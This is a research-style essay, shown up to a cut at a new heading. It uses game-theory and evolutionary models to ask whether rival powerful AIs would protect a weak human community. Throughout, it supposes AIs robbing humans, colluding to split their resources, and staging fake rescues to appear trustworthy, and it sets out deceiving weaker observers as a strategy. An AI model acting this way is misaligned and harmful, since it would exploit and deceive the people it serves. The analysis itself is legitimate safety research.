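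The problem of the strongest agent also arises here. If the players on the ladder know their positions, the first has nobody above her and keeps the $2. The second expects nothing from her, so he keeps his, and so on down the ladder. Oesterheld discusses "updateless" agents, which follow the policy they would have chosen before they learned their position. An updateless civilisation that discovered it was the strongest would still spare the others. For other agents, restraint depends on not knowing their position, and he suggests that civilisations might hide from one another partly to preserve this ignorance. Bostrom similarly warns that some prudential reasons for respecting cosmic norms depend on uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation might no longer have.

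### Who counts as weak

The rule requires B to treat weaker agents well but doesn't specify which creatures count as agents. If every insect counts, every civilisation has broken the rule, but if B is free to decide which creatures count, it can exclude humans.

Superrationality rules out some self-serving cutoffs for which agents to protect. Suppose an AI decides to protect only agents at least as capable as itself. A stronger AI that reasons the same way will set its cutoff higher and exclude the first. The same argument applies to a proposed alliance of all AIs above some level of power, because its members would have to worry about a more exclusive alliance of stronger AIs.

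But Oesterheld allows one exclusion. Agents can refuse to help those who don't cooperate superrationally at all, because everyone who does cooperate knows that the exclusion won't affect them. Most people have never heard of superrationality, so an AI might decide that the exclusion covers nearly all of humanity.

In another of his examples, twenty sadists play a donation game in which the prizes are hours spent torturing a slave. If they reason alike, each does better by cooperating, and the total torture goes up. The sadists' cooperation doesn't benefit the slaves, because the slaves aren't players.

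The version based on records also has a difficulty, because B is supposed to check how A treated those weaker than itself. If A is humanity, that record includes factory farming. If animals count, humans have a bad record, and B could exploit humans without damaging its own standing. If animals don't count, the rule doesn't protect creatures that are far enough below the stronger party in ability, and the gap between humans and a superintelligence might be as large as the one between humans and chickens.

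### The cost of protecting others

A civilisation that spends resources on weaker neighbours may lose to one that doesn't. Suppose two civilisations start at the same size, and one gives up 1% of its growth rate to protect the weak. By the time its rival has doubled 100 times, growing by a factor of about 10³⁰, it has doubled only 99 times and is half the rival's size. If it gives up only a millionth of its growth rate, it is less than 0.01% smaller than its rival at that point.

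Even a modest handicap could undermine the argument, because the civilisations that grow strongest will be in C's position. Suppose half of all civilisations protect the weak, but protectors are half as likely as the others to become strong. Then only a third of the strong civilisations are protectors, so *s* can't be higher than a third. With the original payoffs, this means B exploits A.

Supporters of the argument reply that protectors could put growth and defence first and keep the weak in small safe areas, which would take negligible resources. Humans would then survive but might not keep much of what they have now. Another reply is that if intelligent life is rare, there are few weaker parties to protect. But rarity also makes C less likely to arrive, which reduces the incentive for protection. Protectors would have a better chance if they helped one another against civilisations that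 rob the weak.

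## Alliances against bullies: three models

A and B are again rival AIs of about equal power, with the human community living between them. An alliance can punish an agent stronger than any of its members without waiting for a stronger civilisation to arrive, but B still needs a reason to join a fight over somebody else's property. Biologists have a similar puzzle about how the victims of bullies acquired allies. Among monkeys and apes, the strong generally take food and mates from the weak, while hunter-gatherers usually share meat and band together against anyone who tries to dominate them.

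### What a bystander loses when a bully wins

*On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (Gavrilets, 2012) explains this without relying on family ties, reputation or repaid favours. In its model, the members of a group differ in fighting strength. Each member repeatedly finds a unit of a resource, and another member, the bully, may try to take it. If the bully is willing to fight and the owner isn't, the bully gets it. If both fight, the stronger one usually wins, and the fight harms both. A third member watches and can join in on the owner's side. This bystander gains nothing directly, because the owner keeps the resource even if they win together.

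The bystander's reward comes later, when the members compete to reproduce. Member *i*'s share of the group's offspring is

*R*ᵢ^β / (the sum of *R*^β over all members),

where *R* is the amount of resources a member has collected and β measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. In Science Illustrated's *Are we hardwired to cooperate or bully?*, Gavrilets gives an example with β = 2. Three members hold one unit each, so each has a third of the offspring. If the first robs the second, they hold 2, 0 and 1. The squares are 4, 0 and 1, so the bystander's share falls from 33% to 20%, although nobody has touched its property.

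The result depends on β. If β is 1, the bystander keeps its one-third share whatever the bully does. If β is one half, its share rises to 41%, so it benefits from the robbery. Gavrilets shows that moving resources from a poorer member to a richer one always harms everyone else if reproduction rises faster than linearly with resources. Tamura and Takikawa, in *Modelling the emergence of an egalitarian society in the n-player game framework*, identify this form of the fitness function as the model's key assumption.

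For AIs, the equivalent of offspring might be a share of all the energy and matter that nobody controls yet. Suppose A and B hold 10 units each, the community holds 1, and β is 2. B can expect 100/201 of the future, or 49.8%. If A takes the community's unit, B's share falls to 100/221, or 45.2%. B would be better off giving up as much as 0.86 of a unit if that were certain to stop the robbery. This answers the problem of relevance even if B cares about neither humans nor its reputation, because a richer A is a more dangerous rival. But it only works if A and B really are rivals. If B only wanted a fixed number of paperclips and A could never threaten them, A's gain wouldn't harm B.

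The incentive weakens as the number of strong agents grows, because they share the harm. With ten AIs holding 10 units each, B would give up at most 0.11 units to stop the same robbery, and would rather let one of the other eight bystanders do it. Gavrilets also found that the effect was strongest in small groups.

### When helping is worth the fight

In the simulations, a fight harms the loser by between 2 and 8, on a scale where one unit of resource is worth 1, and harms the winner by 10% to 40% as much. If B is as likely to lose as to win, fighting harms it by at least 1.1 on average, which is more than it would accept even for certain success. If B is almost sure to win, the average harm can be as low as 0.2, and intervening is worthwhile.

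This probably explains why Gavrilets found that helping evolves only if partners fight much better together than apart. He calculates a coalition's strength by multiplying its members' average strength by *n*^α, where *n* is the number of partners. Two equal partners are therefore twice as strong as one at α = 1 and eight times as strong at α = 3. Helping evolved only when α was at least 3. It evolved more readily when members could judge one another's strength accurately and when the group began with a steep hierarchy. Once helping evolved, bullying became much rarer but didn't disappear. Members evolved to help when they had a realistic chance of winning, so they wouldn't help against a bully that no coalition could beat.

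The formula doesn't suit very unequal partners. If B has a strength of 10 and the community has none, their average is 5, and at α = 3 the coalition has a strength of 40, four times B's own. If humans really add nothing to B's strength, B has to fight A alone on even terms, and in this example it would stay out.

Larger alliances may do better. In Tamura and Takikawa's model, an owner may try to monopolise resources, and a coalition of the other members can punish it. Large groups, variation in strength and small losses from competing all favoured egalitarian behaviour. Gavrilets found the opposite effect of group size, probably because each additional member in Tamura and Takikawa's model can join the coalition instead of merely sharing the harm.

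Inequality can still overwhelm this kind of policing. Raihani and Bshary (2020), in *Punishment*, describe a model by Hare and colleagues in which retaliation by owners or others makes agents respect one another's property. Once the gap between those who hold resources and those who want them passes a threshold, raiding takes over until the gap narrows. If a new AI owns very little and humans own nearly everything, the gap between them might exceed that threshold.

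### Avoiding a bully instead of fighting it

The weak might not need allies if everyone could keep away from bullies. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) tests this with a hawk-dove game, in which two players compete for a resource and each chooses to be aggressive (hawk) or give way (dove). The players are ranked, and when two hawks fight, the higher-ranked player gets *f* and the other gets nothing. The first number in each cell below is the higher-ranked player's payoff.

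| | Lower-ranked plays dove | Lower-ranked plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher-ranked plays dove** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 1 |
| **Higher-ranked plays hawk** | 1, 0.4 | *f*, 0 |

In each round, every player visits one other player, and players can behave differently as visitors and as hosts. They learn by trial and error, repeating whatever has worked well. If rank makes little difference, they settle on a convention where hosts play hawk and visitors play dove, or the reverse. Either convention prevents fights and gives each player an average of 0.7 per meeting, more than the 0.6 they would get if everyone always gave way.

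The top-ranked player stops following the convention once *f* reaches 0.4. Against a dove, it does better as a hawk, getting 1 instead of 0.6. Against a hawk, it gets *f* by fighting and 0.4 by giving way, so once *f* is at least 0.4, it never does worse by being aggressive.

When players meet at random, this spreads down the ranks as *f* rises. At first, the lowest-ranked players can still play hawk when they visit, because most hosts have learned to give way. But once more than half of its opponents are hawks, a player that loses every fight does better by always giving way. In groups of 20, the convention breaks down near *f* = 0.7. The top half then always plays hawk and the bottom half always plays dove, so each bottom-half player gets roughly 0.5 per meeting.

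If players can choose whom to visit, the convention survives at every value of *f*. Players learn to avoid hosts that outrank them and fight at home, so the worst bullies receive few visitors or none. At most about 20% of players become bullies, again near *f* = 0.7, and about 15% do at *f* = 0.9. The surviving convention is always the one in which hosts give way, since nearly everyone can find somebody weaker to visit. The lowest-ranked players earn the most because they have the most visitors.

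In a third version, a player's rank depends on what it has earned. A successful player becomes aggressive, loses its visitors, earns less and drops in rank, so bullies lose their power without anyone organising an alliance against them. The player then becomes cooperative, attracts visitors again and rises. In the long run, all the players spend about the same time at each rank and end up equally rich.

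### Could humans avoid a dominant AI?

Players in this model choose whom they visit but can't refuse a visitor, so an isolated bully still visits others and plays hawk against them. Similarly, the community could stop dealing with A, but it couldn't stop A from trying to take the solar farms.

The model also lets a host benefit from a bully's visit, because a host that gives way gets 0.4. When all hosts give way, an ordinary player earns 1 from its own visit and 0.4 from an average of one visitor, for a total of 1.4. A bully with no visitors earns 1. If each visit instead took 0.1 from the host, the ordinary player would earn 0.9, less than the bully. The community's losses to A are more like this second case.

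Isolation also weakens a bully only if its power depends on others coming to it. In the example, a bully that earned more than 0.4 a round from its own mines and factories would stay ahead of the average player even with no visitors. Partner choice might therefore restrain an AI that still needs customers and suppliers, but not one that can build everything for itself. Foley and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their model, which assumes that bullies don't obstruct other players or change the game. But A could buy up the alternatives or block the roads out of its territory.

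People who could physically move to B would come closer to real avoidance, as in Thompson's model of rival territories, but B would accept them only if their work was worth having. The right to refuse a partner also helped cooperation spread in Majeski's simulation, but the more powerful states held that right.

### A tournament with avengers

An unpublished computer tournament makes punishment by third parties part of the rules that players follow. It starts from the repeated prisoner's dilemma and adds death, unequal power and a public record of aggression. A player's points are its power, which affects the payoffs in each meeting, and a player whose points fall to zero dies. Anyone who defects first against a player that isn't an aggressor receives a public label as an aggressor. Three strategies matter most:

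- **Avenger** cooperates until its partner defects, then defects against that partner forever. It also retaliates against labelled aggressors, even if they only attacked somebody else.
- **Enforcer** opens with defection against aggressors but otherwise plays tit-for-tat.
- **Opportunist** defects against weaker players and plays tit-for-tat with the rest.

The programmer counts a strategy as nice if it never defects first against a non-aggressor. In the standard version, 60 of the 150 players are nice. About 15 of these, or 25%, are alive at round 200, compared with under 1% of the others. In a version with 50 Avengers and 50 Opportunists, about 25 Avengers and no Opportunists survive on average.

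Avengers seem to be essential. Without them, the game sometimes ends with an Opportunist as the only survivor, and Enforcers aren't enough to prevent this. The programmer doesn't know why. One likely reason is that an Enforcer returns to cooperation as soon as the aggressor cooperates, so an aggressor can regain each Enforcer's cooperation by accepting one bad round.

Two further versions relax the assumption of a public record. In the first, players that cooperate with each other become allies, and anyone who attacks one of them first becomes an enemy of all its allies. The results barely change. In the second, the other players mistake the victim for the attacker in half of all first attacks. Opportunists then win slightly more often and slightly fewer nice players survive, but the nice alliance still usually wins. According to the programmer, habitual attackers can't escape blame every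 time, and being blamed once is enough to turn their allies against them.

This is encouraging for A's peers but less so for the community. The figures count survivors by strategy, not strength, so they don't show whether any weak players survived. Even in the standard version, three quarters of the nice players die. A strong player could probably survive a false accusation, but a community that A had already robbed might not survive an attack by the avengers too.

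The tournament also gives players information automatically, through labels that appear whenever a player attacks, and it starts with a large number of committed avengers. Real agents would have to provide both for themselves. Suppose A would gain 10 by robbing the community, and each avenger can make A lose 1 by giving up 0.5 itself. Fifty avengers would make A lose 50, so A leaves the community alone. Five would make A lose only 5, so A robs the community anyway, and the avengers, like lone enforcers in the donation game, are worse off for responding. Other nice players can also benefit from the protection while leaving the fighting to Avengers, and survival rates don't show whether an Avenger would gain by doing the same.

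Average survival rates also don't determine what the strongest player should do. Suppose the nice side wins 90% of the time and its members share everything equally, while in the other 10% one aggressive player takes everything. Each of the 60 nice players can expect 1.5% of the total. The 90 others average about 0.1% each, but an AI strong enough to be the final winner in a third of the aggressive victories can expect 3.3%. That AI does better by being aggressive, even though almost all aggressive players die.

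The programmer thinks the results have interesting implications for the real world, but admits that the set-up is fairly simple and may not apply there. Another researcher draws a much bolder conclusion from tournaments about dividing scarce resources, in which a strategy of taking turns won and hoarding strategies did badly. He argues that this refutes Bostrom's claim that hoarding would serve almost any goal, and that anyone who disagrees should produce a hoarding strategy that wins.

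Critics replied that a limited game can't rule out strategies it doesn't include, and that a superintelligence might find some nobody had thought of. One also objected that the tournament players were too alike, and that an agent that began with far more power than everyone else might well do best by hoarding. Even if the result held more widely, it would be of limited use to humans, because A and B can also take turns robbing the community.

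### When the strong join forces

Writers who doubt that rival AIs would protect humans often point to the European colonial powers, which fought one another constantly and still divided up much of Africa and Asia. A people that tried to play two empires against each other had to rely on occasional meetings with foreign envoys, while the empires knew each other's history and negotiated all the time. AIs might have a similar advantage over humans, since they could exchange offers far faster and perhaps inspect one another's code to check that promises were genuine. They might even build a joint successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals, and then there would be no separate rivals to restrain each other. Humans couldn't easily join such an agreement, because they couldn't check what they were agreeing to.

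The colonial record is somewhat mixed. The empires often fought each other, and local peoples allied with one or another of them. One defender of the optimistic view argues that these choices mattered, and that the Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Pequot. But he doesn't claim that colonised peoples generally ended up better off. He mainly hopes that AIs which partly share human values would find human welfare a natural thing to agree on, and would form an alliance around it. Humans' protection would then depend partly on the AIs' final benevolence.

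In Gavrilets's model, the bystander can help the victim or stay out, but can't share the loot as the empires did. The next table adds that option and robbery by B alone. A and B again hold 10 units each, β is again 2, and each percentage is B's share of the future.

| What happens | Community holds 1 | Community holds 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody robs the community | 49.8% | 33.3% |
| A takes everything | 45.2% | 20% |
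| A and B split it equally | 50% | 50% |
| B takes everything | 54.8% | 80% |

B has good reason to stop A from taking everything, but it does better by sharing the loot than by protecting the community, even if protection requires no resources. The difference is tiny when the community holds 1 unit, and B then prefers sharing only if it gets at least 47% of the loot. A modest disagreement over the split could therefore leave the community unharmed. When the community holds 10 units, B prefers to share even if it gets only a quarter. A small, poor community might therefore survive as a buffer between two rivals, who have more reason to agree on a split when the community is rich.

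Things that are hard to divide also make agreement harder. A and B can't split a chip factory without breaking it, although one could keep it and compensate the other.

An alliance of strong agents also has a reason to stay small, because any extra member expects a share of the gains without being needed to obtain them. Political scientists call the smallest alliance that can still win a minimal winning coalition. If two AIs can take 90 units from humans without help, each gets 45, but admitting a third cuts this to 30. A winning coalition can likewise impose burdens on outsiders, such as the whole of an electricity shortage.

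Fairness among the members doesn't prevent this. *Evolution of Fairness and Group Formation in Multi-Player Ultimatum Games* (Nishimura, Okada and Shirata, 2015) observes that people often exclude others from a group and then divide the benefit fairly only among the members. The third AI could be excluded too, which gives it some reason to side with the humans, but this helps only if the AI and the humans together are strong enough to resist.

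### When a weak ally is worth having

A weak ally's one advantage over a strong one is that it may accept a smaller share. Ihara (2024), in *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution*, works out when this is enough. In the model, two of three animals are in conflict, and the third can help either of them or stay out. A coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths multiplied by a synergy coefficient, *s*, which is above 1 if they fight better together. A side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength on both sides. Each member of a losing coalition suffers some harm, and *k* is that harm divided by the benefit of winning.

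If both partners enjoy the full benefit of winning, or split it equally, a helper always prefers the stronger partner. Only when partners divide the benefit in proportion to their strength can the weaker one be more attractive. Suppose A has a strength of 10, B has 9 and the community has 1, and A attacks the community. Ihara's condition for B to help the community is

*s* > 1 + *k*(10 + 9 + 1)/9,

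which is *s* > 1.44 when *k* is 0.2. The table gives B's expected payoff, with the benefit of winning counted as 1.

| Synergy (*s*) | B helps A | B helps the community |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Without synergy, B takes the safer option and joins the robbery, which succeeds 95% of the time and earns B just under half of the loot. At *s* = 2, B prefers a two-thirds chance of winning alongside the community, because it then receives nine tenths of the benefit. But if the fight is over the community's own output, the community keeps only a tenth of it after a victory, which leaves it little better off than if it had been robbed.

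Male primates form alliances both for and against the weak. Ihara tabulates 19 sets of observations from monkeys and chimpanzees. In 14 of them, high-ranking males allied against a lower-ranking male more often than low-ranking males allied against a higher-ranking one. The opposite was true in one group of chimpanzees, where eight of the 13 recorded alliances were against a higher-ranking male and only one was against a lower-ranking male.

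A weak ally can also be valuable because it can decide which side wins. Suppose total strength is 100 and any side with more than 50 is certain to win.

| A | B | C | Community | Can the community decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 47 | – | 5 | Yes, whichever AI it joins wins |
| 60 | 35 | – | 5 | No, A wins alone |
| 35 | 30 | 30 | 5 | No, any two AIs win without it |
| 46 | 25 | 24 | 5 | Yes, A needs one partner, and B and C need the community to beat A |

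In the last row, the community is as useful to A as either of the other AIs and would probably ask for less, so the preference for small coalitions works in its favour. But its influence depends on what the numbers happen to be, since in the third row it has the same strength and no influence.

A decisive community is still at risk if it is rich. In the first row, suppose A and B own 10 units each and the community owns 80. A can take at most 10 from B by allying with the community, but it can take 40 by allying with B, with 95% of all strength on its side. If the AIs owned 45 each and the community owned 10, A could take 45 by allying with the community but only 5 by allying with B. A weak party is therefore safest when it owns little compared with the strength it can add. Humans facing the first powerful AIs might instead own a lot and add little strength, like many colonised peoples, who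 had a great deal of land but few guns.

In some models, an alliance admits everyone. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (Calmettes and Weiss, 2017) simulates 15 selfish individuals who want to dominate and resent being dominated. A coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths multiplied by a factor. This factor rises with the members' ability to gossip, meaning to share grievances and plan a joint response, and falls slightly as the coalition grows. When the factor is small, the strongest individual rules. From about 0.15, a coalition of all 15 sometimes takes over, and above about 0.35 it rules permanently. This still happens when members might shirk in a fight, although it takes slightly better gossip.

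The weak belong to this coalition because including them is only a small burden. With the values that Calmettes and Weiss used, a fifteenth member is worth admitting if it adds at least 0.13% to the combined strength of the other 14. A hundred and fiftieth member must add at least 0.67%, so it has to be about as strong as the average member. Communities that add almost nothing might therefore be admitted to a small alliance but not to a large one. The model also implies that a sufficiently strong individual does better outside the coalition. When the factor is 0.35, this applies to anyone more than about half as strong as all the others combined.

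The community is also in danger if its side wins. Once it has helped A defeat B, A has no rival, and nothing prevents A from robbing the community. The community's help is valuable to A only while B is still a threat, so the community does best if neither AI ever wins. If it has to choose a side, it needs to know beforehand which AI would keep a promise that nobody could later enforce.

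## Protecting the weak as a signal of trustworthiness

How an AI treats the weak might show whether it would keep such a promise. B also has to decide which AIs to trust with its secrets or its spare computing power. If A does not rob people who could not have stopped it, B may conclude that A is less likely to rob B, and prefer A as a partner. B would then have a reason to care how A treats humans, even if B did not care about humans themselves. A's restraint would be a costly signal, an act that reveals what an agent is like because agents of another kind would lose too much by doing it.

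### What people infer from punishment and help

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) asked why people take a loss to punish someone who has wronged only a stranger, in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*. In their model, a Signaller decides whether to take a loss to send a signal, and a Chooser then decides whether to accept the Signaller as a partner. Trustworthy Signallers do best by cooperating when someone trusts them, while exploitative ones do best by defecting. Since the two types differ in their incentives, an AI that cares about nobody could still be trustworthy in this sense.

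Each time, the cost of the signal is either below or above the value of being chosen, and the Signaller sends the signal only if the cost is below that value. The signal is informative if trustworthy Signallers face the low cost more often than untrustworthy ones. Jordan and colleagues suggest two reasons this might be true of punishment. Whatever makes honesty profitable for trustworthy agents, such as returned favours or rewards from leaders, may also reward them for deterring harm to others. Trustworthy agents also tend to have more partners, who can shield them from retaliation. A human community could offer an AI little reward or protection, so both would have to come from other AIs.

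Suppose half of all AIs are trustworthy, and B gains 1 from a trustworthy partner but loses 2 from an exploitative one. If B accepted partners at random, it would lose 0.5 on average, so it accepts nobody. Now suppose 60% of the trustworthy AIs face the low cost, but only 20% of the exploitative ones. Three quarters of the AIs that signal are then trustworthy, and B gains 0.25 on average by accepting one. In general, accepting those who signal pays when

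(chance that a trustworthy agent faces the low cost) / (chance that an exploitative one does) > *c*/*b*,

where *b* is the share of trustworthy agents times the gain from accepting one, and *c* is the share of exploitative agents times the loss. Here the left side is 3 and the right side is 2.

Jordan and colleagues then tested the idea on 1,199 pairs of people recruited online. In the first stage, a Helper chose whether to share money with a Recipient, and a Punisher could pay to punish a Helper who didn't share. Each Signaller played the Helper, the Punisher, or both with different strangers. In the second stage, the Chooser decided how much money to send the Signaller, the experimenters tripled it, and the Signaller decided how much to return. The table compares Signallers who punished or helped with those who didn't.

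| Signaller's options | Act | Share who did it | Extra sent to them (percentage points) | Extra they returned (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish | Punish | 41% | 16 | 8 |
| Punish and help | Punish | 30% | 4 | −0.3 (not significant) |
| Help | Help | 81% | 39 | 25 |
| Punish and help | Help | 82% | 37 | 22 |

When helping wasn't an option, punishers were more trustworthy than non-punishers, and Choosers trusted them more. Once people could also help, punishment revealed almost nothing beyond what helping did. Fear of retaliation probably doesn't explain the extra trust. In a follow-up, Choosers again sent punishers 16 points more in this game, but only 3 points more in a game where a partner's willingness to retaliate mattered.

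These experiments relied on habits that people brought from daily life, where honesty is often rewarded, rather than assigning them different costs of punishing or helping. The results are therefore good evidence about people, but weaker evidence that agents without such habits would send or believe the same signals.

Other experiments also favour help over punishment. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* found that people spent more on both when observed, but the increase was larger for help. Across 24 studies with 21,296 participants, Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman (2021), in *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation*, found that people, even those inclined to punish, preferred partners who compensated victims. If AIs judged the same way, B could gain more trust by replacing the community's stolen chips than by attacking A.

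Doing nothing may also count against B. In *Why we don't always punish*, 73% of participants favoured a partner who had accepted an unfair offer made to himself or herself, but only 45% favoured one who had accepted an unfair offer on somebody else's behalf.

### What A's restraint can reveal

A signal completely separates trustworthy agents from untrustworthy ones if the trustworthy lose less by sending it than they gain from being chosen as a partner, and the untrustworthy would lose more than they gain. Suppose being chosen is worth 10. If the trustworthy lose 1 by sending the signal and the untrustworthy lose 2, both send it and observers can't tell them apart. If the untrustworthy would lose 12 instead, only the trustworthy send it.

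Sparing someone who isn't worth exploiting is therefore weak evidence of trustworthiness. If the community's chips are worth only 2 to A, A would leave them alone to win B's trust, whatever it planned to do to B later. Sparing a rich community is stronger evidence, but fewer AIs will think a partnership is worth giving up that much.

It is less obvious why an exploitative AI would lose more by restraint, since the chips may be just as useful to an honest one. One possible answer is that they value being chosen as a partner differently. Suppose a partnership with B brings an honest partner 2 a round, while a partner that cheats gets 5 once and nothing afterwards. A patient AI, which values each round at 0.9 of the one before, gets 20 by staying honest. An impatient one, which values each round at half the one before, would get only 4 that way, so it plans to cheat for 5. If robbing the community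 brings 8, only the patient AI gives that up to be chosen. B can then infer that an AI which spares the community is patient and would also be an honest partner.

This works even if the community has nothing to offer either AI except loot. However, it protects the community only while B is unsure whether A is patient. Once B knows that A is patient, B would learn little if A robbed the community next year, so B might not end the partnership.

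B would learn just as much if A gave 8 units to B instead, and B would be better off. Signalling can explain why A would give something up to win B's trust, but A will help the weak only if helping them shows B something that a gift to B wouldn't.

### Signals between unequals

A's kindness to the weak can show B how A treats those who can't retaliate. This is most useful to B if B may one day be unable to retaliate. Suppose 40% of AIs treat everyone fairly, 40% are fair to equals but rob the weak, like the Opportunists in the computer tournament, and 20% rob anyone they can. The table shows the chance that A would treat B fairly, assuming for now that no AI pretends.

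| | Before B learns anything | If A robs the community | If A spares the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| B stays A's equal | 80% | 67% | 100% |
| B becomes weaker than A | 40% | 0% | 100% |

A's robbery of the community is a fairly minor warning to B if B expects to remain A's equal, but a decisive one if B expects to fall behind. Rival AIs that often overtake one another would therefore have the most reason to watch how the others treat humans.

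But an AI also has the most to gain from deceiving a B that expects to fall behind. If every AI that is fair only to equals spares the community while B is watching, seeing restraint raises B's estimate only from 40% to 50% in the second row, and half of the AIs that spare the community will rob B once it is weak.

B may also think that how A treats humans is no evidence of how it would treat AIs. Few banks would refuse a farmer a loan because he treats his chickens badly. A's treatment of one weak party is evidence of how it would treat another only if A sees them as the same kind of thing, and a weakened AI might still differ from a human in ways that matter to A.

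A much stronger observer may not need the signal. In the example where 60% of trustworthy AIs and 20% of exploitative ones signal, suppose B is so strong that it loses only 0.1 by accepting an exploitative partner. A third of the AIs that don't signal are trustworthy, so B still gains about 0.27 on average by accepting one. B therefore accepts everyone, and no AI has a reason to signal.

When the observer is the weaker side, it can't check what a strong agent shows it. Suppose the community is deciding whether to give A control of its power stations. An honest AI might gain 10, but a deceiver that planned to keep the power stations might gain 100. If sending a signal means losing 12, the signal no longer deters the deceiver and may even deter the honest AI. A can also stage the signal, for example by rescuing people from a robbery that it arranged. The humans might not discover this, even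 if B does.

### A disposition that others can detect

All these signals are acts, so they don't settle what A does when nobody is looking. The philosopher David Gauthier suggested in the 1980s that agents might judge one another's dispositions as well as their acts. He compared a straightforward maximiser, which cheats whenever it would gain by cheating, with a constrained maximiser, which cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate, even if it could gain by cheating. If the two looked alike, the straightforward maximiser would do better. But Gauthier thought that people can partly see one another's dispositions, so constrained maximisers can often find each other and make agreements that exclude the others.

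How transparent they have to be depends on the payoffs. In the original table for A and B, each gets 3 if neither seizes anything and 1 if both do, while a lone seizer gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. In all other cases, both sides seize. A constrained maximiser then expects 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*, and a straightforward one expects 1 + 4*rq*. Constraint is better when

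*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

If half the population is constrained, two constrained maximisers must be at least 2.5 times as likely to recognise each other as a cheat is to fool one of them. If only a tenth is constrained, the ratio must be at least 6.5. If constrained maximisers recognise each other 80% of the time (*p* = 0.8), cheats can succeed at most 32% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second.

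Constrained maximisation is the best reply to unobserved defection, because a constrained maximiser doesn't start cheating when it is alone. But constraint benefits an agent only by attracting partners, and a community with nothing to offer isn't a partner. Gauthier accepted that the morality he was defending excludes those who can't contribute to mutual benefit. An AI could therefore be a perfect constrained maximiser towards B and still keep robbing humans.

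The humans' best hope here may be that simple dispositions are easier to recognise. B could find it easier to confirm that A never robs anyone than that A never robs anyone it expects to need, because the second rule depends on predictions that A may revise. This advantage disappears if B can also read A's predictions.

### Cooperating without looking at the cost

People sometimes show their character by helping without first working out the cost. Someone who agrees to help a friend move house without asking how many boxes there are seems more reliable than someone who asks first. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, built a model to explain why people care about one another's motives as well as their actions. Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, built a version in which the players meet only once. The cost of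 cooperating is in an envelope, which the first player may open before deciding what to do. The second player sees whether the first player opens it and can walk away.

For example, suppose cooperating always brings A 2 and B 3. Cheating has a 90% chance of bringing A 1 and a 10% chance of bringing it 10. Whenever A cheats, B loses 50. If A opens the envelope, it will cheat when cheating would bring it 10, so B would lose 2.3 on average and walks away. If A leaves the envelope closed, cheating would bring it 1.9 on average, which is less than 2. A therefore cooperates, and B stays.

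The example depends on the large temptation being rare and cheating being very harmful to B. If the large temptation came up one time in five, A would expect 2.8 from cheating and would cheat without looking. If cheating took only 10 from B, B would stay even with a partner that looked. Hilbe and colleagues likewise find that cooperating without looking can be an equilibrium when serious temptations are rare and giving in to them is extremely damaging.

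An AI with this habit would leave the community alone even when its warehouses were unusually full. But B insists on the habit only because cheating would harm B, and B has no similar reason to mind if A calculates the value of robbing humans. An AI may also find it hard not to calculate what the solar farms are worth, because it could do so almost instantly, perhaps as part of some other calculation, and B might not be able to tell.

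The evidence from people is mixed. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reported that people cooperate without weighing the cost partly to impress observers. However, an entry of the same title in FORRT's atlas of replications lists one 2024 attempt to replicate the work as a failure.

In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) reported five related experiments with 13,073 participants. In one, people could pay up to 10 pence to help the victim of an unfair exchange, and could check the exact cost first. 78% checked when their later partner couldn't see whether they had, compared with 69% when the partner could. Helpers who hadn't checked went on to return 48.7% of the money their partners entrusted to them, compared with 43.5% for those who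 had.

Not checking was therefore an honest signal, and people seemed to use it, but it earned them little. Partners sent 63.4% of their money to helpers who hadn't checked and 60.6% to those who had, a difference that was significant only among participants who understood the instructions well. For punishers, Engeler and Raihani found no significant difference in either trust or trustworthiness. A quick decision to harm someone is harder to interpret than a quick decision to help, so an AI could have trouble proving its good character by attacking robbers.

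### Programs that read each other

AIs might be able to inspect each other's dispositions directly. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes work published in 2014 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who ran tournaments in which programs could read each other's source code before playing a single prisoner's dilemma. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two versions of FairBot cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages.

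Two FairBots can cooperate even though each needs proof about the other first, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists. Their cooperation doesn't depend on the threat of punishment or the prospect of meeting again.

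FairBot would also cooperate with a community that always cooperates, because it could easily prove that the community would cooperate. But it would get a payoff of 3 when it could have gotten 5 by defecting. A slightly more complex program also checks whether its partner would cooperate with a program that always defects. If so, the partner cooperates with anybody, and the program can safely defect against it. This program still cooperates with FairBot. Reading code can thus help the strong trust one another without protecting those who can't read code.

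Other agents could change this by refusing to cooperate with programs that rob unconditional cooperators. Suppose a share *m* of the agents A meets have this policy, while the rest cooperate unconditionally. A gets 3 in every meeting if it spares everyone. If it robs those it can, it averages 5 − 4*m*, so it does better by sparing them only when *m* is above one half. In reality, some meetings matter more than others. If the humans own most of what A could hope to gain, the agents with this policy would have to offer A even more than it could take from the humans, and a few friendly AIs with little to trade wouldn't be enough.

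### An AI that changes its own goals

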